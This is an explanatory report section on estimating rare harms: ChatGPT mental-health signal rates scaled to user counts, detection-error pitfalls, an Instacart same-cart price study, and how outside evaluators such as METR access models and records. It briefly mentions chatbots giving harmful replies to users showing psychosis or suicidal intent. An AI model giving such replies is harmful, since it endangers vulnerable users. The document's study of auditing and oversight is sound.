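### From a small rate to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user instead of per conversation. Multiplying them by the 800 million weekly users cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives large numbers. For Claude, Sharma and colleagues used a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

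| What the company looked for | Rate | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |

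The ChatGPT categories overlap, so the first three numbers can't be added together. They count people who may need careful treatment, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. If 1% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania got a harmful reply, that would be 5,600 people a week. OpenAI estimated that an update reduced inadequate replies by 65% to 80% across its mental health categories, but did not publish the rate that remained in ordinary use. An automated grader judged 92% of the new model's replies adequate on difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, but OpenAI warns that such tests do not represent typical use. Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the replies they judged.

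Rates this small are sensitive to detection errors. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag 0.16% of all users, and about 61% of those flags will be wrong. OpenAI also notes this sensitivity and calls its figures initial estimates. For the Claude figures, Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations by the same user, so 76,000 conversations could involve far fewer people.

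Even so, a chatbot that gave a harmful reply to every user with signs of psychosis or mania, and to nobody else, would easily meet the insurance regulator's 2% limit.

### The Instacart price study

Researchers can also ask volunteers to use a system at the same time and compare what they see. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes a test of Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, by three organizations, including Consumer Reports. In September 2025, 437 volunteers in five sessions put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their carts at the same time and took screenshots. They chose store pickup to exclude differences in delivery costs. The researchers removed incomplete or incorrect submissions and analyzed the remaining 193.

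About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total.

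The researchers estimate that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That would require one family to get the highest prices all year and another to get the lowest. If Instacart reassigned prices at random every week, most of the difference would even out.

Instacart replied that its price tests are "short term, randomized" and "never based on personal or behavioral characteristics", according to *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* (2025), an article in the economics newsletter Economic Forces. The article points out that prices can differ without targeting. A seller may vary them at random to learn how demand responds, or to keep rivals from undercutting a predictable price. Prices may also change with supply and demand, but that is unlikely to explain the differences here because everyone shopped at the same time.

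The study found no meaningful relationship between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. This supports the company's account but doesn't confirm it, and the newsletter's conclusion that the study "found randomized A/B testing" is too strong. A hidden subgroup of 2% would have about four members among 193 shoppers. Prices could also depend on something the survey didn't cover, such as how often a person compares stores. Many shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, which is consistent with either random assignment of accounts or sorting by customer type. Instacart advertises tools that can tailor offers to new customers or to those who live near a competing store, but this doesn't establish that it used them in these tests.

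A follow-up study could separate these explanations by creating accounts and randomly giving them different shopping histories, as the 2004 resume experiment did with names. An auditor with Instacart's records could instead try to predict each customer's price group from all the data the company had about them. If the assignment was random, no method would reliably predict new customers' groups better than guessing.

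Even if the prices were random, that would not show whether shoppers lose from the practice. Economic Forces argues that shoppers benefit from random variation around a constant average, because they buy more when prices are low. But a family that needs the same groceries every week gains little from this variation, and the average may not stay constant. Instacart says its pricing software can raise the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%.

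### Access to users, records and models

The Instacart researchers needed only volunteers and a public app because any customer can see prices. But few people would let strangers read their conversations with a chatbot, so studying those usually requires the company's help.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR, design their own studies of Claude use (Anthropic, 2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the categories of answers and their percentages. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, confidential information, potential misuse and accuracy, but it could not block a result for being inconvenient. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers why.

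This is enough to estimate how common a known harm is, but less useful for finding a small, unexpected subgroup. The researchers could not read the conversations to check a suspicious category. They tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories for Claude's users. Repeated privacy reviews also made it impractical to keep revising a question, as Anthropic's own staff do over several weeks. An auditor needs to be able to revise questions this way to follow one clue to the next.

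By contrast, evaluators who test a model directly can change a suspected cue and see how the model responds, but without user conversations they cannot discover from real use which cues to try. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version labeled "railfree" and the model's unedited reasoning, but did not list any user conversations among the materials. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

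An evaluation's purpose can also limit which harms it finds. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to safety claims. OpenAI also hopes they will protect against blind spots, but an evaluator who starts from the developer's claims is likely to examine harms the developer has already considered.

Evaluators who work inside a company can overcome these limits if they have both the records and the model. They could search for users with unusual outcomes, read a few conversations to find a possible cue, and change that cue in new prompts to test whether it caused the harm. To do this independently, they would have to choose their own questions and be free to publish without the company's approval. They would also have to protect the users. Some people in the Claude study had written about abuse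 or suicidal thoughts, so evaluators should open individual conversations only when they cannot tell from summaries whether a suspected subgroup is real.
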